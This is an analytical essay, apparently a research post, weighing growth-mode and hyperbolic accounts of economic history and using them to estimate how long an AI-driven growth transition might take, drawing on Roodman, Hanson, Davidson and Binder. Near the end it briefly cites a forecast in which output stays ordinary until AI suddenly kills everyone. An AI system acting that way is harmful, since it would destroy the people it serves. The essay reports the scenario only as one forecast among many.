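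Supporters of growth modes would see a long plateau followed by a transition, while supporters of the hyperbola would say that growth fell behind its trend after AD 1 and later caught up. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) offers no considered view, but notes that a rough plot of doubling time against output puts the industrial era almost exactly on trend. We should expect this if nineteenth-century growth made up for a medieval shortfall.

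The trend also gave fairly stable forecasts of when output would become infinite. In AI Impacts' analysis of De Long's series, extrapolating growth from about AD 1 to 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 gives around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century. These dates are close together for such different periods, but the forecast date did change from one period to the next, and output has since fallen well behind the trend.

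### Where Roodman's model is surprised

Roodman ran a stricter check by fitting the model only to the data before each estimate, then comparing the estimate with the model's predictions. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, higher than in about 19 out of 20 simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the previous high estimates. The four estimates since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions.

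High and low surprises come in runs, whereas they would follow one another at random if the model were right. Roodman's test rejects their independence (p = 0.007), and he concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past. Three high estimates in a row followed by a run of low ones are much stronger evidence against the model than a single estimate at the 95th percentile, which a correct model would produce once in every twenty tries.

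The model also does poorly when Roodman includes estimates back to 1 million BC. Fitted to that longer record, it gives humanity only about a 2% chance of ever taking off from its starting point. He suspects that the same parameters can't describe the periods before and after language evolved. This supports some kind of break in prehistory, though not necessarily one caused by farming.

### Can the premodern data show a hyperbola?

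The most direct test would be to look for acceleration before industrialization, because any curve that includes the last three centuries will show growth rising with size, whether the rise was gradual or sudden. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce a positive b.

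Garfinkel repeated Kremer's kind of regression on population data that end before industrialization. With data from 10,000 BC to 1700, the confidence interval for b runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. This includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of about 1. If longer time periods get more weight, b is significantly above zero for most end dates, but mainly because of a single period, 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that period, b is indistinguishable from zero for end dates up to roughly the Industrial Revolution.

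Roodman replied that rejecting a b of 1 doesn't settle much, because growth accelerates towards infinity with any b above zero. His point is fair, and Garfinkel's interval only narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel's regression also handles random shocks more crudely than Roodman's model. The premodern data are too weak to establish hyperbolic growth, but they don't rule out a mild form of it.

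Garfinkel puts little weight on his own regressions because he considers most of the data extremely unreliable. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Christiano largely accepts the criticism and notes that if the population estimate for AD 1 were off by a factor of 1.5, that would be enough to change the apparent trend.

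In Roodman's series, output doubled every 840 years before AD 1 and every 830 years from then to 1500. If true output in AD 1 was lower than estimated by a factor of 1.5, the doubling times become 960 and 630 years, so growth sped up during the farming era. If it was higher by the same factor, they become 750 and 1,230 years, so growth slowed down. One bad estimate could therefore have produced the long plateau that seems to support growth modes.

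Christiano has another argument for early acceleration, which needs only rough numbers. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the 10,000 years before that, far more than anyone believes. Even if it only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years. Growth must therefore have been slower at first.

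The argument works, but it doesn't show that the acceleration was continuous. In Roodman's figures, population rose from 5 million in 5000 BC to 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500. That is 34-fold growth before AD 1, compared with the 24-fold growth there would have been at the rate of the following 1,500 years. All of the early acceleration therefore comes from including the period before 5000 BC, when growth was very slow. Supporters of growth modes already count that acceleration as the transition to farming.

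### Which account deserves the benefit of the doubt?

If we can't settle the question with the early data, the prior plausibility of each view matters more. Christiano favours continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters. The more parameters a curve has, the less likely any particular version of it is to be true before we look at the data. He adds that after 1500, where the data are best, growth visibly accelerated through several doublings, and that a curve made of three exponentials fits this period terribly.

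Garfinkel doesn't think the period after 1500 helps much. A transition between modes need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially when it spreads unevenly between countries. The arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes, a one-off event, also raised populations in Europe and Asia. This weakens Christiano's objection to growth modes in general, but once a transition can have any shape and last several centuries, the theory makes few predictions about it that could turn out to be wrong.

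Garfinkel's positive case for a break comes mostly from economic history. The prominent economic historians he has read describe industrialisation as a change in how growth worked. For example, industrial economies could burn coal, whereas farming economies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Industry also began in Britain, even though China had roughly 30 times as many people and comparable technology. If growth depended mainly on the number of possible inventors, we would expect China to have produced more of the key inventions than Britain, but it produced few of them.

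Christiano regards a difference of a few centuries between Europe and China as noise in a model of the last 10,000 years, and thinks China would probably have industrialised later on its own. Garfinkel answers that almost all economic historians agree China was not on the way to industrialising. Treating the difference as noise is reasonable for a model this coarse, but if the model allows random delays of about 500 years, it is compatible with almost any date for the Industrial Revolution, so the actual date is little evidence for it.

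Christiano and Garfinkel agree more about farming. Christiano accepts that a break is plausible there in principle, because total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow, and growth can jump once the faster-growing part becomes large. He sees no equally simple reason for a jump in the shift to industry. Garfinkel lists many differences between farming and industrial economies, but Christiano responds that having so many makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all happen together. Garfinkel suspects that the changes did trigger one another, though he admits that the existing explanations aren't satisfying.

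Garfinkel leans towards a break but calls the two accounts at least comparably plausible. That seems about right for industry. The case for a break is stronger for farming if the usual population estimates are even roughly correct, because small errors couldn't explain a fall from 60,000 years to 1,320.

### Two centuries of steady growth

The recent past is a bigger problem for the hyperbola because the data are good. Erdil objected that output per person in the United States and Britain has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries, when hyperbolic growth should have sped up greatly. In a model with random shocks, this steadiness could be due to chance, but the less likely it is under the model, the more it counts against the model.

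In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output per person had grown at that average rate throughout, growth in total output would have slowed from about 4.6% to 2.4% as the economy became vastly larger. The early growth came partly from immigration and settlement, so the United States is not an ideal test of how growth depends on size.

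Christiano thinks Britain is a better example for the nineteenth century, when it was the leading economy, and growth there did speed up. Output per person, adjusted for inflation, was about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew 0.8% a year in the first century and 1.6% in the second. He estimates that a hyperbolic model would have predicted that the growth rate would quadruple rather than double. He also concedes that such models do not predict the slowdown since about 1960.

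He attributes the shortfall mainly to falling birth rates. Kremer's mechanism requires extra output to lead to more people, but in the twentieth century richer families began to have fewer children. This explains why a real acceleration stopped. It also means that the link between output and growth can break, and a curve fitted across such a break combines periods in which growth worked differently. A plateau fits the last 60 years better than a hyperbola does.

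Erdil came partly round to Christiano's view during their exchange. He accepted that the path of total British output was evidence for a smoother model, such as a hyperbola, and said he now understood why someone might prefer the hyperbola if it predicted the record better overall. But he still wouldn't trust it to estimate the chance of a sudden speed-up, which was the question he cared about.

Christiano suggested a contest in which each model would predict each century using only the data from before it, and the model that gave higher probabilities to what actually happened would win. He expected the hyperbola to win, and said that his own informal attempts had favoured it. Erdil thought he might be right, but had not yet written down a version of the growth-mode model precise enough to enter.

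## How long would an AI-driven change take if it followed the earlier ratios?

Erdil wanted to know the chance of a sudden speed-up. A simple way to guess how long one would take is to multiply the old-doubling ratios from earlier transitions by the time the world economy takes to double today.

### The old ratios in today's years

The IMF expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to an Associated Press story by Kurtenbach (2026). At those rates, the world economy would double in about 22 and 20 years, respectively. At a round 3%, it would take 23 years. The table applies the ratios found for farming and industry to both 23 years and Hanson's older doubling time of 15 years.

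| Old-doubling ratio | Where it comes from | If the economy doubles every 15 years | If it doubles every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Farming, with Hanson's foraging rate | 2 months | 3 months |
| 0.2 | Industry, 1730–1903 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 0.3 | Industry, 1700–1950 | 4.5 years | 7 years |
| 0.47 | Industry, Hanson's CES curve | 7 years | 11 years |
| 1 | Upper limit of Hanson's claim | 15 years | 23 years |

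The top row is the least reliable. It assumes that foragers doubled every 230,000 years. If they doubled every 22,000 years, the same change to farming would imply an AI-driven change lasting two or three years instead of two or three months. The ratios of 0.2 and 0.3 are based on the best data, so this method's most defensible answer is three to seven years.

That answer is for the world. Britain, with a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7, is the better precedent for the country where the change begins. The IMF expects the United States to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, and at that rate its output would double in about 30 years. Applying Britain's ratio to that doubling time would give an American transition of 9 to 21 years.

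### Hanson's and Erdil's forecasts

Hanson's own forecasts are at the short end of these ranges. In his 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, he expected the next transition to take "a few years at most" and to leave the economy doubling every week to month. In his IEEE Spectrum essay of the same year, he wrote that if the change were as gradual as the one to industry, output would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

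Erdil argued that nobody could have seen past transitions coming more than about half a doubling time ahead. The world economy now doubles roughly every 20 years, so he concluded that we should not expect any sign of the next transition until it is less than a decade away.

Hanson's forecast of three years is shorter than the 7 to 11 years the table gives for his CES curve because he started from a shorter doubling time. On that curve, the industrial economy eventually doubles every 6.3 years, and 0.47 of 6.3 years is three years. He seems to have used the same doubling time for his forecast of a "week to a month". Dividing 6.3 years by 60 to 250, the speedup proposed in the essay, gives nine days to five and a half weeks. Starting from 15 years gives three weeks to three months, which is much further from what he wrote. Both forecasts therefore seem to depend on a growth rate that the world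 economy has never reached and has recently been moving away from.

Hanson simulated such a transition in the paper where he fitted the curves. He gave the new mode a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same low CES power as industry, 0.094. In the simulation, the new mode first became noticeable in 2041, when it raised that year's growth rate by 6%. By 2047 the economy had grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040, provided it had not run into limits. If the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, the CES formulas give the following timetable.

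| Time since growth was 6% above its old rate | State of the economy |
|---|---|
| 3.1 years | Growing fast enough to double in a year |
| 3.8 years | Growth rate has covered 10% of the distance to the new one; output doubles every 5 months |
| 6.8 years | Growth rate has covered 90% of the distance |

The 10% to 90% measure behind the ratio of 0.47 covers only the last three years of this timetable, and output is already doubling more than twice a year when those three years begin. People living through the change would surely date its start earlier and count nearly seven years, slightly more than one doubling at 6.3 years per doubling. Between the 10% and 90% marks, output would double about 34 times, growing 17-billion-fold. That is hard to imagine in an economy, so the later part of the timetable reflects the formula more than any likely future.

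### The speed-up has to carry over too

In Hanson's model, a transition lasts about 6.34 times the new doubling time, divided by the CES power, almost regardless of the old doubling time. A past ratio therefore gives the right length for an AI transition only if growth speeds up by about as much as it did then and the power is similar. The next table shows how the length varies with the speedup and the power. It assumes that the economy now doubles every 23 years and allows for the old economy's growth.

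| New doubling time | Speed-up factor | Length with industry's power (0.094) | Length with a plain sum (1) | Length with farming's power (2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | 520 | 3 years | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 year | 23 | 70 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 2.6 years (growth of 30% a year) | 9 | 200 years | 19 years | 8 years |

If the change to annual doubling had the same power as the change to industry, it would last about three doublings of the old economy, and Hanson's rule would fail. With a plain sum, it would last 0.29 of a doubling. Estimates of the time needed to reach annual doubling range from three to seventy years.

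Hanson's paper argues that even a modest new mode would end soon. With a "slow" doubling time of two years, twenty doublings would last only forty years. But if the transition to that mode were as gradual as industry's, it would take about 150 years, nearly four times as long as the mode itself.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain even within Hanson's data. His preferred CES curve suggests that the next economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which he calls a "remarkably precise estimate". These figures are close together because three past speed-ups happen to be similar, and one of them is the jump from growth in animal brain size to growth in human numbers. His sum of exponentials, which fits almost as well, suggests doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. With a plain sum's power of 1, the transition would take about four months for the shortest doubling time and 35 years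 for the longest. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

The CES power of 0.094 is also doubtful, because Hanson estimated it together with the 6.3-year doubling time. If the industrial transition instead took 265 years, as in the sum-of-exponentials model, and ended with output doubling every 15 to 23 years, it lasted 12 to 18 of the new economy's doubling times. A transition to annual doubling that lasted the same number of doubling times would take 12 to 18 years, which seems a better estimate from the industrial precedent than 70 years.

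Whether an AI-driven change would be as gradual as industry's depends largely on whether AI replaces people, which would mean a high CES power, or makes them more productive, which would mean a low one. Hanson writes in the IEEE Spectrum essay that machines have so far mostly made people more productive, by taking over some tasks and raising the value of the rest. He compares tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. So far the water has climbed a slope, flooding a few tasks at a time, but it might reach a wide plateau of tasks that people do about equally well. A small further rise would then flood most of the plateau at once. If there is such a plateau, the power for AI should be closer to farming's than to industry's. If some essential tasks stand well above it, people would remain necessary for longer and the power would be lower.

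### A fast AI sector and the four-to-one test

A two-sector example shows what sort of growth the replacement case would produce. Let AI output triple every year beside the rest of the economy, and let total output be the sum of the two. If A is AI output and R the rest, which for now does not grow, output doubles over the next year when

3A + R = 2(A + R), so A = R

The first one-year doubling therefore starts when AI produces as much as everything else. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of that, so total output has risen from 1.012R to 2R, a factor of 1.98, which is just short of a doubling. Growth of 0.4% a year in the rest of the economy is enough to complete it. In the table, the rest grows by 3% a year, starting from 100.

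| Year | Rest of the economy | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, then doubles again in a single year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's four-to-one test, which requires a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

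The general form of the test gives a different answer. Take a doubling in 1.3 years, in which time AI output grows by a factor of 3^1.3, or 4.17. With a static rest, the sum is

4.17A + R = 2(A + R), so A = R / 2.17 = 0.46R

To pass, output would have to double over some period of 5.2 years before that point. But AI output was almost nothing 5.2 years earlier, so total output has risen only from R to 1.46R, or by 46%. If non-AI output grows by 3% a year, the total rises by 68%, still too little. With that 3% growth, the economy fails the test for every doubling time from about 1.1 to 5.8 years. For example, it doubles in two years after growing by only 44% in the previous eight.

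Calling the change "slow" depends on choosing one year as the final doubling time and on AI output growing no faster than threefold a year. If AI output quadruples each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is half of the rest, and total output has grown by about two-thirds in the previous four years. Hanson's scenario falls further short of "slow". With a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, industry's CES power and today's growth as the starting point, output grows by only about 40% in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

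Adding the two sectors together assumes that neither makes the other more productive. If AI makes human workers more productive while it is still a small part of the economy, total output starts to rise earlier and the takeoff is slower. But a company might keep its best systems for its own research, so that little of their work appears in measured output until they are very capable. AI output could then go from almost nothing to a large amount in much less than four years.

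### Models that time capability

Most of the work in the rest of this section starts from how AI systems improve or from what factories need to build more factories. None of it relies on the length of earlier transitions. The results are all in years, but they measure how long different things take, so they are not directly comparable.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could perform all of them, whether or not anyone used it to do so. He guessed that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He also expected effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year over this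 period, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate.

Allowing for the uncertainty in both numbers, Davidson gave a 25% chance that the interval would be under one year, 50% under three and 80% under ten, if such AI arrives by 2100. In his simulations, AI's own contribution to AI research shortened the interval by a factor of about 2.5. When he assumed that full capability needs 100,000 times less computing power, the chance of an interval under one year rose to 40%.

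These guesses are three years old, and Davidson said at the time that they were not robust. The most useful part now is his separate estimate for use. He thought that if people keep control of the systems, actual deployment would take around ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organisations that stand to lose would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. The three years for capability is 0.13 of a 23-year doubling and the ten years for use is 0.43, so the choice between them moves the result across almost the whole range of ratios found for industry.

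A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines how quickly AI could speed up AI research. It gives an upper limit on research when people still do some of the tasks:

most research possible = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is 0.5, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research at most fourfold, and AI that can do 90% raises it at most a hundredfold, however much computing power it has. Growth slows near the limit because people have become the scarce input, but the limit disappears if AI can do all of the tasks.

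The paper also finds that sustained exponential growth requires efficiency improvements as well as more capable AI. These improvements let the same hardware run more automated researchers, much as population growth adds human ones. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which can't sustain exponential growth in this kind of model. AI could therefore do most research tasks long before a large acceleration, though the model covers only research and doesn't predict when total output would follow.

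### Models that time output

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, starts where Davidson's capability measure ends. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes that AI and robots can already do all human work and estimates how fast physical production could then expand. Binder combines American input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. He uses these to calculate the fastest an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

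With today's production methods, the maximum growth rate is about 0.53 a year if robots cost money and factories keep their present hours, a doubling time of 1.3 years. If everything runs day and night, the maximum is 0.71, a doubling time of just under one year. Binder's shorter essay from August 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers), rounds this to one doubling of physical output a year.

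The economy can't grow that fast immediately because rapid growth needs far more machinery, metals and construction than the United States now produces, and much of the country's existing capital is in housing, shops and hospitals. Binder's model calculates the fastest path from the present mix of industries to the fastest-growing one without letting consumption fall. It uses energy output as the best single proxy for the size of the economy, since everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

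| Energy output compared with today | Years after full automation, present hours | Years after full automation, running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes the longest, and by the third the economy is close to its maximum growth rate. These figures assume that new factories start work immediately and that almost all the extra output is invested. Binder estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years with more realistic delays and saving, and with factories running day and night. If people save 30% of output and construction takes a year, it would take nearly seven years.

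The amount invested has little effect on the timing. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The whole economy doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of output a year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. The difference is only about seven years because the sector soon grows mostly from its own production, like the small, fast-growing sector in Hanson's explanation of short transitions.

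At present hours, the change from today's growth to nearly the maximum takes about six years, or 0.27 of a 23-year doubling. That is close to the ratio for industry, but growth speeds up only about 18-fold in Binder's account, against 60-fold or more in Hanson's, so the match is not evidence that the old ratio still applies. Binder's path fails the four-to-one test at the first doubling unless growth has already sped up. That doubling takes 4.3 years, and at today's growth rate the world economy grows by only about 70% in the 17 years before it. Binder thinks the economy would probably have shifted towards automation before that doubling. The later doublings pass easily, because each takes more than a quarter as long as the one before.

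The model's largest assumption is that the count of years starts with full automation already achieved and a planner directing investment. According to the introduction to a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This objection seems right, and it also applies to how long the change would take. Six years is close to the shortest time physical production would need, and laws, land disputes and cautious investors could make the change much longer.

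| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Share of a 23-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | Noticeable departure in growth | Output doubles annually | 3 years | 0.13 |
| Davidson, 2023, capability | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | 3 years (median) | 0.13 |
| Davidson, 2023, use | AI does 20% of economic tasks | AI does more than 95% | about 10 years | 0.43 |
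| Binder, 2026 | Full automation | Energy output has doubled once | 4 to 5 years | 0.17–0.22 |

The two estimates of three years agree only by coincidence, since one measures the time for a change in output and the other measures the time for a change in what AI could do if people used it. The stages would probably overlap, because investors are unlikely to wait for the last tasks to be automated before building automated factories. The total would then be less than 16 years, or 0.7 of a doubling, which is the sum of ten years of deployment and Binder's six.

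### What forecasters expect of growth

Many economists expect no change of growth mode. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots can do every task in an autonomous factory. On average, they gave it a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in the unconditional forecast. The economy would be 25% larger in 2050, but its doubling time would fall only from 28 years to 20, a speed-up by a factor of 1.4. A transition that small would be hard to date, and there would be no need to apply a ratio to it.

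Experts also see some chance of much faster growth than the median forecast. In the institute's later survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At 10%, output doubles in a little over seven years. That is far outside the experience of advanced economies, but still several times slower than in Binder's model.

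Others make explosive growth their central forecast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published scenarios, including a modest gain based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work and a rise in growth from about 2% to 18% a year. The fastest comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. In the paper's version of his scenario, growth stays on its historical trend until the end of 2026, which leaves at most four years for the change. For growth to make most of the rise from 2% to 30% in that time, the CES power in Hanson's formula must be about 4.5, almost twice the value for farming. Aschenbrenner's timetable is therefore more abrupt than either historical transition when measured in doublings of the new economy, even though its final growth rate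 is far below Hanson's.

The same comparison includes a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, in which growth stays ordinary until AI suddenly kills everyone. Output would show no transition in that case, however quickly AI's capabilities had risen. Measures based on output can't rule this out because they track AI's economic effects rather than its capabilities.

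### Has output departed from its trend?

World output has not departed from its trend so far. Growth is 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and is forecast to recover only to 3.4% in 2027. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that strong investment in AI is offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. But spending on chips and data centres raises output as any investment boom would, and does not show that AI has started to replace labour across the economy. The IMF also assumes in its forecast that the boom in demand for AI will moderate.

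Measured effects on output are also small compared with what the systems can do, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which finds little direct evidence of how much a given gain in capability raises total output. A predicted change in capability could therefore be well under way before the predicted change in output has begun.

The lack of a departure is weak evidence against a coming transition, as Erdil argued when he warned against expecting signs more than a decade ahead. On Hanson's curve the visible warning is much shorter. Starting from today's growth of 3.1%, with a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks and industry's CES power, growth would run at these rates:

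| Years since growth was 6% above normal | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 18.5% |
| 4 | 68% |

An economy growing at a continuous rate of 69% doubles in a year. The initial rise of 0.2 percentage points is half the size of the fall between 2025 and 2026, so nobody would recognise it as the start of an AI-driven change. Even 3.9% could pass for a good year. Only the third figure is clearly outside the normal range of recent decades, so the first clear sign would come about two years before output doubles annually.

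A slower transition would give more notice. In the two-sector example, growth reaches 6% when AI still produces only 4% of output, three years before the first one-year doubling starts. If Binder is right about the order of events, the first signs would appear in particular industries, because machinery and metals output would double within months of full automation, while energy output would take years to double.

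## Do economies change on a clock of doublings or a clock of years?

Multiplying an old ratio by today's doubling time gives a sound forecast only if the processes behind a transition speed up along with the economy. The growth of new industries plausibly does, but raising and educating a child takes at least as long as it did in 1800. If slow processes like this delay the transition, one forecast to last a fifth of a doubling, or five years, could take decades.

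The two earlier transitions fit neither clock exactly. On Hanson's dates, the change to farming took about 3,000 years and the change to industry took 173, which is 17 times shorter. If transitions took a fixed number of years, the two would have been equally long. If they took a fixed share of the doubling time that preceded them, the change to industry should have been about 250 times shorter, because the doubling time was 230,000 years before farming and 900 years before industry. If the doubling time for foragers was instead 22,000 years, the expected factor is 24, which is closer to the actual 17.

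We can learn very little about short, fixed delays from these dates. Suppose every transition includes 25 years that nobody can shorten, because a new generation has to grow up with the new methods. That is less than 1% of the farming transition and 14% of the industrial one, well within the uncertainty of the dates. But a transition that would otherwise take five years would take 30, six times as long. So the old ratios could be accurate for both earlier transitions and still be a poor guide to the next one.

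### Reasons to expect adjustment to speed up

A new sector that turns its output into more of itself grows at its own rate, however slowly the rest of the economy grows. At present, the supply of people limits that rate. Manufacturing, mining and construction employ about a quarter of the world's workers, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so doubling the number of factories also means finding people to run them. Robots that could do the work would remove this limit. In the paper's toy example, automated factories can copy themselves every two years and their owners use three-quarters of them for this, so the stock grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. The paper adds that living things suggest doubling times of days or weeks are possible, though a factory needs mines and suppliers, unlike a bacterium, which finds its materials ready-made.

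New methods also spread faster than they used to. Jason Crawford notes in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* that farming advanced by about a kilometre a year. Industrial methods crossed oceans in books and machines, and countries that started late could adopt a century of improvements at once. In their economics textbook, Cowen and Tabarrok put Japan's growth from 1950 to 1970 at 8.5% a year, enough to double output per person in about eight years. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Chartbook 450*, gives 8.1% a year for China over 44 years, which is a 31-fold increase, or nearly five doublings. Schools, firms and laws also had to change in both countries, and they changed much faster than in Britain or the United States.

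In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson estimates that making and retiring machine workers as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth rates, because people take so long to rear and educate. Firms would train a few machines intensively and copy the best ones. Crawford adds that managers could test each change to such a workforce against a standard benchmark and keep whatever worked, which is hard with employees who differ from one another and keep leaving. Hanson also expects organisations to decide faster by giving authority to fast machine minds, with slow human committees and regulators playing only a minor role, though that would require political consent as well as technology.

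### Reasons to expect it to take years regardless

Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, still thinks AI will probably take decades to transform most sectors. He argues that every transition has to begin by relying on the previous age's technologies. For now, people must adapt AI to each new function and rethink their organisations around it, so the change happens "at the speed of humans".

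His example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, to pump water out of mines, but horses were still the main way to plough a field or pull a carriage until the early 1900s. The first engines moved up and down, which suited pumps but not wheels, and they burned so much fuel that they were economical mostly at coal mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a century to appear. Engines weren't practical for farms until the lighter internal combustion engine arrived. Railways increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried the goods to and from the stations.

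Most of those delays came from engineering, so they might shrink if AI speeds up engineering. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasise delays that come from people and organisations. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. In their example of new medicines, AI may well speed up discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If discovery took five years and trials seven, making discovery ten times faster would cut the total only from 12 years to 7.5.

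Past technologies also spread slowly. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. Where such lags matter, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) traces them largely to a lack of schooling and openness to trade. A lack of schooling is hard to fix quickly, because a child needs about a dozen years at school however fast output grows.

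Even a modest delay matters a great deal in a fast economy. Suppose investors reinvest all they can, but new capacity starts work only L years after they pay for it. The capacity that opens today then depends on the size of the economy L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). The growth rate g therefore satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

where r is the growth rate the economy would have without the delay. The table gives the resulting doubling times.

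| Doubling time without a delay | With a 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 25-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 years | 901 years | 903 years | 907 years | 917 years |
| 15 years | 15.7 years | 18 years | 21 years | 28 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years | 8.2 years |

A 25-year delay slows a farming economy by 2%, too little for any historian to detect, but it lengthens a one-year doubling time to 8.2 years. That is still faster growth than the world economy has ever sustained, so fixed delays don't prevent rapid growth in this model, but they make further speed-ups less useful. With a ten-year delay, production methods that are twice as fast shorten the doubling time only from 4.6 years to 3.5.

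Another objection is that societies may not survive very fast growth. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that present institutions could not support growth of 30% a year, and that forecasts of such growth implicitly assume massive violations of property rights. In its view, China's growth of around 10% is a poor precedent because China started from a much lower base. It compares the problem to accelerating in a car, where passengers can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. However, nobody has measured how much acceleration an economy can take.

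### How fixed are the delays?

Crawford's history gives a reason to expect a faster change this time. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took centuries. On his dates, the change from horses to engines took about 200 years, or 0.22 of a 900-year doubling time. The same share of today's 23-year doubling time is five years. His forecast that this change will take decades therefore assumes that human delays, which hardly affected the earlier ratios, will now determine how long the change takes.

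Economies might not need years to adapt if AI can do the adapting. Human engineers had to find uses for earlier technologies, but a sufficiently capable AI system could look for useful work itself, much as a skilled immigrant finds a job without anyone redesigning the economy. Even a skilled immigrant, though, may need years to earn trust and a senior position.

Crawford's phrase "for now" allows for this possibility, and so does Arvind Narayanan. *AI as Normal Technology*, which he and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out their general framework and counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says this framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. He also thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Much of the disagreement is therefore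 about whether and when AI will stop depending on people to put it to use.

New producers can also bypass old ones. *History of Transition Inequality*, a post on Hanson's blog, estimates that after Europe, Africa and Bali changed to farming, 20 to 50% of the population came from invading farmers and the rest from locals who learned to farm. An automated company could likewise take customers from a competitor that was slow to reorganise, but it couldn't so easily bypass a court, a planning office or a drug regulator.

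Some of those obstacles are policies that governments could change. Kapoor and colleagues object to assuming that a bottleneck settles the question, and ask whether computer simulations or redesigned regulators could speed up drug testing. Other delays are harder to remove. To learn whether a drug is safe over five years of use, researchers need either five years or a simulation good enough to replace a five-year trial.

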